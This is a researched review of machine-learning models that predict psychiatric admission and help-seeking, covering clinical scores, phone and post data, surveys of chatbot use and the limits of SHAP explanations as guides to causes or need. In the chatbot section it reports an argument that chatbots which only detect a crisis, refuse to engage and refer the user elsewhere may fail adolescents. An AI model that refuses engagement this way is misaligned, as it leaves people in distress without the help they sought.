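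Of the four measures, poor functioning was the most strongly linked to admission. A difference of one standard deviation, a typical difference between patients, went with a 49% higher rate of admission. The rate was 20% higher for the same difference in fluctuations in functioning, 15% for severity of illness and 13% for fluctuations in severity. At the five new organisations, the model's c-index, a version of the AUC that takes account of when people are admitted, was 0.80, which was 0.11 higher than for a model with only age, gender, diagnosis and severity. Adding each organisation's usual admission rate raised the c-index to 0.84, which suggests that admission depends on local habits as well as on the patient's condition.

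Only 1.9% of the patients at the new organisations were admitted, including 11% of those the score flagged and 1.7% of those it did not. These figures imply that the score flagged about one patient in fifty and caught roughly a tenth of the admissions. To be included, patients needed at least five of each rating within six months, so the results may not apply to people who see clinicians less often.

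Taquet and colleagues found no significant difference in the c-index between white and non-white patients. *Predicting psychiatric hospitalisation using routinely-collected measures*, an appraisal on the mental-health research website The Mental Elf, notes that this comparison tests only how well the score ranks people within each group. The same score could still mean a different risk for a white patient than for a non-white one.

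Other models don't transfer well even between neighbouring hospitals. Ren, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders*, analysed 52,237 admissions to four Boston hospitals in one health system. They used age, sex, race, diagnoses and length of stay to predict readmission within 30 days. Logistic regression reached an AUC above 0.6 at only one hospital, Massachusetts General. Models usually did worse at hospitals other than the one they were trained on.

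The effect of length of stay even changed direction. According to the regression weights, ten more days in hospital were associated with 17% lower odds of readmission at Massachusetts General and 14% higher odds at Brigham and Women's. An explanation that was correct for one hospital's model would mislead staff at the other. Ren and colleagues then gave more weight to patients in the training data who resembled those at the target hospital, but this didn't help. The hospitals therefore seem to differ in more than their mix of patients.

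The two studies predict different outcomes, but the contrast may also come partly from their features. Clinicians' ratings describe the patient's condition and probably mean much the same everywhere, while length of stay also depends on how a hospital works.

### Explaining a flag in words

Ahmed and colleagues had Llama 3, a small open-weight model, sort patients' complaints and extract details such as alcohol use and housing from clinical notes. Adding these features raised the AUC of their boosted trees from 0.74 to 0.76. A gain this small may not appear in other data. In *Predicting One-Year Psychiatric Rehospitalization Using Natural Language Processing and Machine Learning Methods* (2026), the text of discharge summaries did not improve predictions of readmission, and previous admission was the only independent predictor.

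Ahmed and colleagues had a language model turn SHAP values into short texts that explained to clinicians why a patient's predicted risk was high or low. The model received the patient's SHAP values and characteristics, along with statistics about the other patients. Two experts checked 100 of these texts against the patients' records and SHAP values and found one error, a 92 that should have been 93.

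The 99% therefore measures how faithfully the texts reported the SHAP values, and any weakness in those values carries over into the texts. The feature with the largest SHAP values was the number of visits in the past two months, and even a fluent description of it doesn't explain why the patient keeps coming back. The researchers did not test whether the texts changed clinicians' decisions or their trust in the model.

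### Six months in practice

From November 2018 to May 2019, four community mental-health teams in Birmingham tested Garriga and colleagues' model. Every two weeks, each team received a list of the 25 patients with the highest scores. The 60 clinicians, most of them nurses, covered 1,011 cases and answered a first set of questions about 935 of them. They disagreed with the prediction in 7% of cases. In 81%, they were already managing the risk or had been in touch with the patient in the past week. They planned an extra call or visit in 114 cases (12%).

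A week later, the clinicians reported whether the prediction had been useful in each of 856 cases. They said it had not been in 340, so they found it useful in about 60% of cases. Garriga and colleagues conclude that it was useful in 64%, but that figure is a share of the answers ticked (602 of 942), and clinicians could tick several benefits for one case. One team saw no use in 145 of its 202 cases, and the researchers could not find out why. In 175 cases, clinicians reported that the prediction had helped them try to prevent a crisis.

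The study had no control group, so it cannot show how many of the patients who got an extra call would otherwise have had a crisis, or whether the lists took time away from other patients. After a week, clinicians rated the risk lower in 17% of cases and higher in 8%. Some of that improvement would have happened anyway, because patients picked when their risk looks highest tend to improve on average.

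Garriga and colleagues argue that they could not observe whether flagged patients would have had a crisis, because that would have required clinicians to ignore the warnings. A trial could avoid this problem by giving lists of flagged patients to some teams while others work as usual.

No controlled trial of the Birmingham model seems to have followed. The closest later work tested outreach to people picked by a model, which the American veterans' health service also does. In *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach*, Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues (2025) worked with a county in Kansas whose crisis team could contact 100 people a month. Their random forest ranked people who had left jail in the past three years by their chance of returning within a year. In the last year of test data, 82 of the 100 people with the highest scores returned, 12% more than with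 a ranking by the number of recent jail bookings. In the field trial that followed, outreach worked best for the people at highest risk and affected their use of mental-health care, ambulance call-outs and contact with the justice system. However, the model predicts returns to jail rather than psychiatric crises.

Randomised trials have tested ways to reduce missed appointments, one of the warning signs in the Birmingham model. *Prediction without intervention* (Flagel, 2026) cites three trials in general medical care in which staff phoned patients a model had identified as likely to miss an appointment. The calls cut missed appointments by a median of 39%. No study has compared reminders for patients picked by a model with reminders for everyone, so it is unclear how much the predictions contributed.

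### MaST in the English health service

Several NHS trusts already use a different tool, the Management and Supervision Tool (MaST), which ranks a community team's patients by their risk of needing a psychiatric hospital or a crisis service within 28 days. Patel, Oram and colleagues (2022), in *Derivation and Validation of the Management and Supervision Tool (MaST)*, developed its algorithm on 2,620 patients of one trust and tested it on 107,879 patients of five others, a much broader test than the Birmingham model had. The strongest predictors included a recent crisis, several past crises and frequent contacts in recent weeks. Between 64% and 80% of crises occurred among the fifth of patients with the highest scores. If 1% of all patients have a crisis in a given month, 3% to 4% of those in the top fifth do.

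The other 20% to 36% of crises occurred among patients with lower scores. This matters because the tool also identifies people who may need less care. The Zero Suicide Alliance says lower-risk patients might be better served by primary care or a voluntary organisation.

The evidence that MaST improves care is weak. Patel and colleagues report an audit in which crises and hospital stays became shorter after the tool was introduced. In a related abstract, *The Management and Supervision Tool (MaST)* (2022), they disclose that Holmusk, the company behind the tool, fully funded the study. Health Innovation North West Coast's *Digital tool delivers mental health boost* reports efficiency gains of about £1.7 million in six months at Mersey Care, the first trust to try the tool, and attributes them to a shift in activity from hospital to community care. But the Health Economics Unit, which evaluated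 the tool there, notes that Covid-19, a new data system and a redesign of services made its effect harder to show. Any of these could have shifted care out of hospital without MaST.

More trusts are nevertheless adopting the tool. Bradford District Care NHS Foundation Trust announced the tool's introduction in May 2026 (*Roll-out of decision support tool for community mental health services*, 2026), and National Health Executive's *NHS trust pilots tool to strengthen community mental health care* describes a pilot in the Black Country, near Birmingham. If a trust introduced the tool to its teams in random order, the teams still waiting for it would serve as a control group.

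## What do phones, online posts and chatbot conversations add?

People who never contact a service leave no clinical record, but most of them carry a phone, and many write online about how they feel. Researchers have trained models on data from phones and posts, hoping to find people unknown to services. So far, most of these models estimate symptoms or diagnoses rather than help-seeking, and they have been most accurate for people who had already told researchers a lot about themselves. Many people have also started talking to chatbots about their distress, but outsiders can see very few of those conversations.

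### Phone data and students' symptoms

*Predicting and Understanding College Student Mental Health with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Roy Chowdhury, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) used data from 217 students at Dartmouth College in the United States, covering 2017 to 2022. The students' phones recorded movement, location, sleep, phone use and nearby conversation. About once a week, the students also answered the PHQ-4, a short questionnaire on anxiety and depression scored from 0 to 12. The model predicts which of four categories a student's score falls into: normal, mild, moderate or severe. It therefore predicts mental-health status, not help-seeking. The score alone doesn't show whether a student is already in therapy or about to ask for it.

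The researchers picked 35 of the 172 available features and sorted them into five behaviour categories: leisure, "me time", phone time, sleep and social time. For each category, they calculated a score in two steps:

1. They compared each feature with its average across all students and usually added a point if it was higher. Sleeping longer than the average of about 7 hours, for example, added a point to the sleep score.
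2. They trained a random forest to predict this count from the features, and then replaced each point with the feature's importance in the forest.

A small neural network then predicted the symptom category from the five scores. People can read the scores but not how the network combines them.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One model for all students, two phone-use features | 28% |
| One model for all students, 35 features | 60% |
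| A separate model for each student, 35 features | 70% |
| A separate model for each student, the most important half of the features | 65% |
| A separate model for each student, five category scores | 91% |

Personalisation added 10 percentage points and the category scores another 21. The second gain is surprising because the scores are calculated from the same 35 features and contain no new information. Fewer inputs can still help, since a network with 35 inputs easily overfits the roughly 160 data points each student supplied. But the test was also easy because the researchers split the data at random, so a model could train on a student's answers from just before and after the one it had to predict. They also don't report the accuracy of always guessing a student's usual category, which may be a strong baseline for students whose mood changes little.

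A separate model for each student can't find students nobody knows about, because it needs well over a hundred questionnaires from each one, and anyone who has those answers already knows how the student has been feeling. For a new student, the relevant figure is the 60% from the single model for all students, which is probably too high because the same students were in its training and test data.

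The explanations also need careful interpretation. Walking was the most important feature in the leisure score for 90% of students, but the forest that produced this ranking was predicting the researchers' own count of above-average features, so the ranking doesn't show what affects mental health. The sleep score is more informative because it mattered for predicting symptoms in 95% of students, but this doesn't show whether bad sleep came before or after low mood.

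Roy Chowdhury and colleagues associate phone use in social and dining places with worse mental health and phone use at home with positive activities. Their correlations between time on the phone and symptoms show the opposite pattern, at −0.01 in both social and dining places and +0.02 at home. But these correlations are too close to zero to support either reading. The largest correlation with phone time, 0.03 for total time, accounts for about 0.1% of the variance in symptoms.

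### The language of posts and searches

In the best-known study of social-media language, *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*, Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues (2018) obtained the Facebook posts of 683 consenting patients of an American emergency department, 114 of whom had a recorded diagnosis of depression. Using only posts from before the first recorded diagnosis, their model reached an AUC of 0.69, or 0.72 when they limited it to the six months before that diagnosis. The language that predicted a diagnosis expressed sadness, loneliness, hostility and self-preoccupation.

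Later work supports this only in part. Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, compared Black and white Americans who had reported their own symptoms. More severe depression was associated with more frequent use of "I" among white participants but not among Black participants. Models that predicted severity fairly well for white participants did poorly for Black participants, even when trained only on Black participants' posts. The study was not an exact replication, because its target was self-reported depression rather than a diagnosis, but it shows that a method's average accuracy can hide very poor performance for one group.

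Search histories have given similar accuracy in much smaller samples. *Utilizing Machine Learning on Internet Search Activity* (Birnbaum, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) used the Google searches of just over a hundred young people to distinguish those with psychotic disorders from healthy volunteers, with an AUC of 0.74. The AUC for predicting relapse was slightly lower, at 0.71.

A diagnosis is a poor target for finding people who have not asked for help. In the Facebook study, people with undiagnosed depression counted as healthy, so the model learned to treat their language as typical of people without depression. Those undiagnosed people are the ones a service would most want to find. All the participants had been to a hospital, so the results may not apply to people who avoid health care altogether.

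### Which posts get a professional reply?

A post on a counselling forum is already a request for help, so the data can show who gets an answer. *Predictors of Professional Responses in Nonprofit Mental Health Forums* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses records scraped from YiDianLing, a Chinese platform where people post anonymously and counsellors reply for free. The researchers started with 18,572 records and kept 11,154 after removing empty posts and those that a program could not assign to a topic. They predicted how many professional replies a post would receive and how long the replies would be.

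On held-out data, boosted trees explained 28% of the variance in the number of replies, compared with 18% for a linear regression with a penalty for large weights. For the length of replies, boosted trees explained 28% and the regression 24%, so the model that is easier to interpret did nearly as well. Most of what determines whether a counsellor replies is therefore missing from the data, which included nothing about the counsellors or the users' age and sex.

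Page views had the largest average SHAP value for predicting the number of replies (0.187), followed by title length (0.073). Because the target was the logarithm of the number of replies, page views typically changed the predicted number by about a fifth. But nobody knows a post's final number of views when it appears, and replies may attract views. Page views are therefore useful for describing popular posts but much less useful for predicting which new posts will go unanswered.

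Depression was the topic of 55% of the posts, but it lowered the predicted number of replies, while school, marriage, family and relationships raised it. Geng and colleagues suggest that counsellors who can't provide clinical treatment are cautious about answering people who may be ill. There may also be too many such posts for the available volunteers. Longer posts and posts with strongly negative emotion got more and longer replies. Posts written between Monday and Thursday got more replies, but not longer ones. The researchers found similar patterns on a second Chinese platform.

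They recommend that forums show counsellors more of the posts that few people have viewed and help users write more informative posts. They also warn that encouraging people to write longer or more emotional posts could burden them further. Nobody has yet tested whether these changes would get more people an answer.

### How many people turn to chatbots?

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for mental-health support range from a few percent to about half. *AI Chatbots May Change How Young Adults Seek Mental Health Support*, a Rutgers University release, covers American adults. *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support* (University of Bath, 2026) reports a survey of the university's own students. *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) surveyed pupils in English schools, and the Youth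 Endowment Fund's *AI and Teenagers* covers teenagers in England and Wales. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a national panel.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rutgers University | US adults aged 18 to 24 | Using chatbots for mental-health support | 34% |
| University of Bath | 2,020 students | Support in the past six months | 25% |
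| Youth Endowment Fund | Nearly 11,000 people aged 13 to 17 | Support in the past year | 25% |
| McBain and colleagues | 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 | Ever asking for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| Okechukwu and colleagues | 24,132 pupils, mostly aged 11 to 18 | Support in the past year | 2.7% |

Age accounts for some of the differences. In the American survey, 24.1% of those aged 18 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice, compared with about 10% of those aged 12 to 14. More than half of the English pupils were in the 11-to-14 stage of school. But even 10% is well above the English pupils' 2.7%, and the Youth Endowment Fund found 25% among teenagers in England.

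The wording of the question probably matters more. Okechukwu and colleagues asked pupils where they had gone for mental-health support and listed AI beside options such as websites and specialist services. Many other researchers ask people what they use AI for and list mental health as one of the uses. Someone who told ChatGPT about a bad day might say yes to the second question but not count it as support when answering the first. The American question, about advice when "sad, angry, nervous, or stressed", is broader still.

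The length of time each question covered can't explain the gap between the American and Bath surveys, because the question about a whole lifetime produced a lower figure than the one about six months. The date of the survey matters, since use is growing quickly. The English pupils answered between February and May 2025, while the American figure is from November 2025. The American figure had risen 47% from 13.1% in an earlier round with slightly different wording, although *AI use surging for mental health help among young people*, a Harvard University news article (Powell, 2026), puts the rise at 60%.

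Samples also differ in who chose to take part. At Bath, only 9.1% of the invited students responded. If students who use AI for mental health support were more likely to respond, the true share could be far below 25%, and it could be as low as 2.3% if no non-respondents used AI this way. Surveys also differ in which population they measure. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI use it for this purpose. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* gathers estimates of 5% among American students in early 2024 and 49% among American adults with a past or present mental-health condition. A planner should therefore not apply a percentage from one survey to a different population.

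The surveys are more consistent about who uses chatbots for support. At Bath, more than a third of students with very low wellbeing used them for this. In England, pupils were more likely to have used AI if they had more symptoms of depression and anxiety, had self-harmed or often felt lonely. In the Youth Endowment Fund's survey, 38% of victims of serious violence had turned to a chatbot for support, compared with 23% of teenagers without such experiences.

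### Instead of professional help, or as well?

The Rutgers survey found that people who used chatbots for support were not more likely to seek professional help. But McBain and colleagues found that younger Americans who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the past six months were more likely to have used a chatbot for advice (27.7%, compared with 19.2% overall). Both results may be right, because the age groups differ and talking to a doctor is not the same as looking for a therapist.

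Of the 662 English pupils who had used AI, 92.1% had also received other support, though this includes support from friends and family. Nearly half (46.1%) had been in contact with formal services. Still, 63.2% wanted more support than they had received.

None of these surveys can show whether chatbots keep people away from services. That would require following people over time or comparing chatbot users with similar people who don't use them. The surveys do show that most of this help-seeking is hidden from other people. Among young Americans who had asked a chatbot for advice, 63.3% had told nobody about it.

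### What companies detect

Chatbot companies could notice a crisis before any service does. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI reported working with more than 170 clinicians to train its model to recognise distress, calm the conversation and point people to professional care. It had also made crisis hotlines easier to reach and begun routing some sensitive conversations to safer models. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people worldwide, based on the 800 million weekly users it reported that month. By comparison, the American 988 crisis line received about 155,000 contacts a week in 2024.

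OpenAI also estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Signs this rare are hard to detect reliably: if a detector caught 90% of such messages and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others, only about 1 in 110 flags would be correct. A wrong flag does little harm if the chatbot only mentions a hotline, but much more if it stops the conversation or alerts someone.

There is little evidence from outside the companies. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* (2026) reports a survey by the research organisation Surgo in which young people described using a chatbot because they were struggling and felt they needed support. In 41% of these cases, the chatbot had not suggested professional help. Some of these young people may not have needed a referral, so the 41% is not a failure rate for crises. Hao Yu, one of the researchers behind the American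 survey, told Powell that companies had promised guardrails but there was little evidence of how well they were keeping those promises.

Schleider and Morris (2026), in *Debate*, argue that chatbots that only detect a crisis, refuse to engage and refer the user to a crisis line may protect developers while failing adolescents who need help at that moment. They also consider open-ended, therapy-like conversations with untested chatbots risky. They want chatbots to connect users to evidence-based support instead. Morris works at Koko, which provides online mental-health support, so he is partly arguing for the kind of service he offers.

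### Old training data and private evidence

Most of the models in the earlier sections were trained on data from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Donnelly and colleagues used American surveys from 2015 to 2020, the Birmingham records end in 2018, and the posts on One Psychology end in January 2021. A student who would have written to a counselling site in 2019 may now write to a chatbot, and a model trained on the old data would still predict the post. Chatbots could also persuade more people to see a professional, and the surveys can't show which effect is larger.

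Forecasts of totals can adapt to this better than predictions about individuals. A model such as SARIMA, which de Boer and colleagues used for the Dutch helpline, follows recent demand and would adjust to a gradual shift within weeks, though a planner could still mistake the fall in calls for a fall in distress. A model of individuals keeps its old weights until someone retrains it, and retraining on recorded service use would still miss people who now seek help elsewhere. Survey researchers can at least add a question about chatbots, preferably worded the same way each year.

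Private companies now hold much of the best evidence on early help-seeking. They can see what people write, when they write it and how their messages change over weeks, often from people who have told nobody else. Outsiders have to rely on people's memories or on the few conversations that are public. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used an AI classifier to sort 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. The classifier identified real people explicitly asking for help with a psychological problem in 0.21% of conversations, and any mention of mental health in 4.90%, 23 times as many.

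The larger figure may consist mostly of errors. In a comparison with human reviewers on 370 conversations, the classifier wrongly flagged about 5% of those unrelated to mental health, which would be enough to produce a figure of about 5% on its own. The narrow definition is also closer to help-seeking. However, nobody knows how well a public collection of conversations represents ChatGPT's users.

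A company's published percentage depends just as heavily on its definition, and outsiders can't count the conversations again using a different one. To learn whether certain conversations precede a call to a crisis line or a hospital admission, researchers would have to link chat logs to health records, which would create some of the most sensitive data in this field.

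## Do the explanations show why people seek help, or who needs it?

An explanation shows which features a model uses to predict its target. It doesn't show why people seek help, because a feature can predict help-seeking without causing it. It also doesn't show who needs help, because the target is usually service use, and people with the same need don't all have the same access to services.

### Important features and causes

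In the following invented example, each arrow points from a cause to its effect:

missed work ← distress → seeking help ← intention ← self-stigma

Suppose half of a company's employees are distressed. Of the distressed employees, 80% miss work and 50% seek help. Of the others, 20% miss work and 10% seek help. In a survey that covers missed work but not distress, 42% of those who missed work will have sought help, compared with 18% of the rest. A model trained on this survey will rely on missed work, which gets a SHAP value of +0.12 for anyone who was absent. But if the employer gave everyone more days off, the share who seek help would stay at 30%.

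The right side of the diagram has the opposite problem, which is that a model can give no weight to a real cause. Suppose 30% of people with strong self-stigma intend to seek help, compared with 70% of others, and that 50% of those who intend to seek help do so, compared with 10% of those who don't. Then 22% of people with strong self-stigma seek help, compared with 38% of others. Removing the stigma would raise help-seeking among them by 16 percentage points. But adding self-stigma to a model that already includes intentions wouldn't improve its predictions. Juergensen and colleagues' model of actual help-seeking may have this problem.

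*A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) reports an example from outside health care. The variable "personnel" had no causal link to the outcome but was correlated with it because of a third variable, size. The models gave personnel a large share of the importance and the other variables less. They did well on held-out data but poorly at estimating how the outcome would change if someone changed an input.

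Researchers can use a causal diagram when calculating feature importance. *cc-Shapley* (2026) treats the other features as if an experimenter had set their values, instead of only observing them. In its example, carbohydrate intake carries no information about the outcome on its own but helps a model interpret a glucose reading. Ordinary Shapley values can assign importance to the intake, whereas the new method assigns that importance to glucose. However, researchers have to supply the right diagram, which they can rarely determine from the data alone.

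Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues warn against assuming that SHAP identifies what decision makers should change to get a different outcome. Their article, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, is part of the SHAP documentation, and its co-authors include Scott Lundberg, who introduced SHAP values.

Abuhekmah and Khatatbeh surveyed psychiatric patients only once and suggested that their beliefs about medicines may be useful targets for future interventions. But side effects could make patients both worry about a medicine and stop taking it, and then reassurance might not help. The researchers recommend testing the model on new patients before clinics use it. That test would show whether the model still predicts well, but not whether changing beliefs changes behaviour.

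### What would support a causal claim?

A partial dependence plot, which shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature, can sometimes show a causal effect. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), this requires that the model perform well and that its other features form a valid adjustment set. Roughly, they must include whatever affects both the feature and the outcome, and exclude anything through which the feature has its effect. The model needs to include distress to estimate the effect of missed work in the example, and to leave out intention to estimate the full effect of self-stigma. A model with every available feature may therefore predict best but give the wrong effect for many of them.

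Changing one input and checking the new prediction doesn't solve this, because it holds everything else constant. A treatment that reduced someone's distress would also change their sleep, their absences from work and perhaps their attitudes.

Donnelly and colleagues recommend longitudinal data to find out whether their predictors are causes. Following people over time helps to rule out that getting help changed the predictor, but not that a common cause such as distress affected both. An experiment would give the strongest evidence. To learn whether reducing stigma increases help-seeking, researchers could run a campaign at randomly chosen universities and compare how many students ask for help there and at the other universities. If they can't randomise, they can compare places that introduced a change early with places that introduced it later, provided that help-seeking followed similar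 trends in both beforehand.

### When predicted use stands in for need

Suppose two districts each have 1,000 residents, and the same number in each need care. The clinics are in the northern district, and only people who need care use them.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Residents who need care | 200 | 200 |
| Residents who get care | 120 | 40 |
| Use predicted by a perfect model | 12% | 4% |
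| Residents with unmet need | 80 | 160 |

The model predicts every person's service use correctly, so its AUC is 1. If the county sends its outreach workers where predicted use is highest, they will go north, although the south has twice as many people with an unmet need. SHAP would correctly show that living in the south lowers the prediction, but a reader might take this to mean that southerners need less care. The prediction is exactly right, however, for deciding how many appointments the existing clinics should offer next year.

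### An algorithm that predicted costs

In the best-known real case, from general medicine, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial tool that an American hospital used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The industry estimated that such tools were applied to about 200 million Americans a year. The hospital's patients included 6,079 who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme and asked doctors to consider others above the 55th percentile.

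The tool predicted patients' medical costs in the coming year about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients had $5,147 in costs that year and white patients had $4,995. But Black patients were much sicker at the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, they averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health closed. This raised the share of Black patients in the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

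Costs don't match illness because some sick people get less care. Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, even though everyone in the study had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust and discrimination contribute. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor. No ranking of patients' features could have revealed this effect of the doctor's race, because it is not a feature of the patient.

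The tool did not use race as an input, so deleting race would not have helped. Obermeyer and colleagues instead trained three new models on the same data with different targets, also without race, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
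| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of target nearly doubled the share of Black patients. But the model that predicted chronic conditions found fewer of the expensive patients, which matters if the programme is meant to save money. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and costs. The combined target cut the number of excess chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with white patients at the same score, by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

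Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random within each score band, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health within each band.

### Unmet need in insurance records

German insurance records show little trace of unmet need. Peitz and colleagues found that 7.9% of people who had felt a need but not sought help had seen a mental-health professional, compared with 11.5% of all adults in the sample. The published percentages imply about 6% for people who had felt no need. A model that perfectly predicted contact with these professionals would therefore give people with an unmet need almost the same scores as people without a need. The figures include visits to neurologists, which may explain some of the contacts among people who felt no need.

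According to the records, 64% of people with an unmet need had been to a family doctor but had received no mental-health care. A model that uses records has data on the visit, but it has data on the distress only if the doctor noted it.

Asking people about their needs avoids this problem but can miss those who have symptoms and don't feel they need help. Only 11.5% of the least educated Germans in the survey had felt a need for help, compared with 20.3% of the most educated, although Peitz and colleagues report from their earlier work that less educated people have more symptoms. Among people who felt a need, education made no significant difference to whether they sought help. A model trained on felt need would therefore be better than one trained on records at finding people who recognise a problem and don't seek help, but it would still rank many less educated people too low.

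### Correcting for bias, and what it costs

Researchers have tested bias corrections most directly on postpartum depression. *Comparison of Methods to Reduce Bias From Clinical Prediction Models* (2021) used the records of 573,634 mothers insured by Medicaid, the American public programme for people with low incomes. After adjustment for risk factors, white women's odds of having postpartum depression recorded were 2.06 times those of Black women, and their odds of using mental-health services were 1.37 times as high. These records can't show whether white women were more often depressed or only more often diagnosed. In support of the idea that access differs, AJMC's news report *Study Shows Inequities in Postpartum Mental Health Care Access* describes a study of new mothers with depressive symptoms in which marginalised groups were significantly less likely to get mental-health support.

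A logistic regression trained on the Medicaid records flagged Black women 0.31 times as often as white women, and its sensitivity was 19 percentage points lower for them. One correction, reweighing, gives extra weight in training to combinations of group and outcome that are rarer than they would be if the two were unrelated, so Black women with recorded depression counted for more. This raised the ratio to 0.79 and nearly eliminated the gap in sensitivity. Removing race from the model raised the ratio only to 0.61, probably because other features carry some of the same information.

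Another option is to change what the model predicts. Wong, Saini and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, predicted the results of depression questionnaires that a Los Angeles hospital gives to all patients after a live birth. Among their 19,430 patients, those from racial and ethnic minorities had 1.4 to 1.5 times the odds of white patients of screening positive, the opposite of the pattern in the Medicaid records. The models flagged minority patients more often than white patients and missed fewer of those who screened positive.

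The Los Angeles models had low accuracy, with AUCs between 0.60 and 0.64. Wong and colleagues cite AUCs of up to 0.93 for other models of depression and anxiety around childbirth, but many of those predict recorded diagnoses or use earlier screening results as a feature. Some of the other models' accuracy may come from predicting who gets diagnosed, so the Los Angeles models are not necessarily worse at finding depression.

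Wong and colleagues then added reweighing, which undid much of what the new target had achieved. White patients were among the least likely to screen positive, so the method gave their data more weight, the reverse of its effect in the Medicaid study. The models had flagged minority patients 24 percentage points more often than white patients, and reweighing cut this gap to 2 points. The share of missed cases went from 18 points lower among minority patients to about 2 points higher. The AUC also fell by up to 0.03.

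The models without reweighing probably overstated the difference. An odds ratio of 1.47 implies a gap of at most about 10 percentage points, whatever the overall rate. The comparison is rough because the 24-point figure is an average over several groups, but it suggests that the models raised many false alarms among minority patients and that reweighing then removed part of a real difference. Flagging groups at equal rates is a poor goal when they differ in how often they are ill.

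Whether a model counts as biased also depends on the measure used. Wong and colleagues discuss a Chicago model that its developers considered biased against Black and Latina women because its AUC was lower for them. But it may have missed fewer cases among these women, while raising more false alarms. Obermeyer and colleagues note that a model can't satisfy all the common definitions of fairness at once, so someone has to decide which errors matter most.

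Neither correction adds information missing from the records. Psychiatric News (2021) reports a study suggesting that suicide risk models may be less accurate for Black and Native American patients. It links this to unequal access to care, which affects what health records contain. Screening answers are also imperfect. Wong and colleagues cite research in which low-income Black women reported milder symptoms than other women with equivalent diagnoses.

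### What a readable model can expose

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. One program produced a readable rule that patients with a history of asthma were at lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than others. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the care that lowered their risk.

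Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still chose logistic regression because, although they could have corrected the asthma problem in the networks, they could not tell what other similar patterns the networks had learned.

Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model with some joint terms on 14,199 of these patients, 10.9% of whom had died. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, so the readable model was no less accurate. The graphs again showed the asthma pattern, and also lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also get earlier and more aggressive care. Caruana (2017) adds in slides for a talk that people with asthma often go to a doctor sooner, so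 the model had partly learned the effect of seeking help.

An expert can delete the asthma graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. But the data don't show what would have happened to asthma patients without intensive care, so the new value has to come from medical knowledge. Removing asthma and retraining the model isn't safe, because related features such as wheezing could take over part of its effect. Caruana (2022) considers the unedited model good for health insurers, who want to know what will happen under usual care, but not for decisions about treatment.

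The doctors noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew, but service-use models rarely produce such an obvious contradiction. If a readable model gives men a lower probability of using care, one reader may conclude that men need less care and another that they avoid it, and both will find the weight plausible. Donnelly and colleagues' tree is more revealing because everyone in their sample had seriously considered suicide, so differences in need alone can't easily explain the large differences in use between groups.

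A readable version of the cost algorithm might not have raised suspicion, because it would have shown that earlier costs and diagnoses predict later costs, which is true and unsurprising. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the scores with a separate measure of health. They needed access to the scores, the target and the patients' medical data to do this, but they didn't need a readable model.

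### When predictions change the next dataset

When a service acts on predictions, its decisions affect the data it will later use to retrain the model. If the county in the earlier example sends its outreach workers north and they bring 40 more people into care, recorded use there rises to 160 people, while in the south it stays at 40. The retrained model predicts 16% for the north and 4% for the south, so the north's predicted rate is now four times the south's, up from three. The model is still perfectly accurate, and the new data seem to confirm the decision. But 160 people in the south still have an unmet need, compared with 40 in the north.

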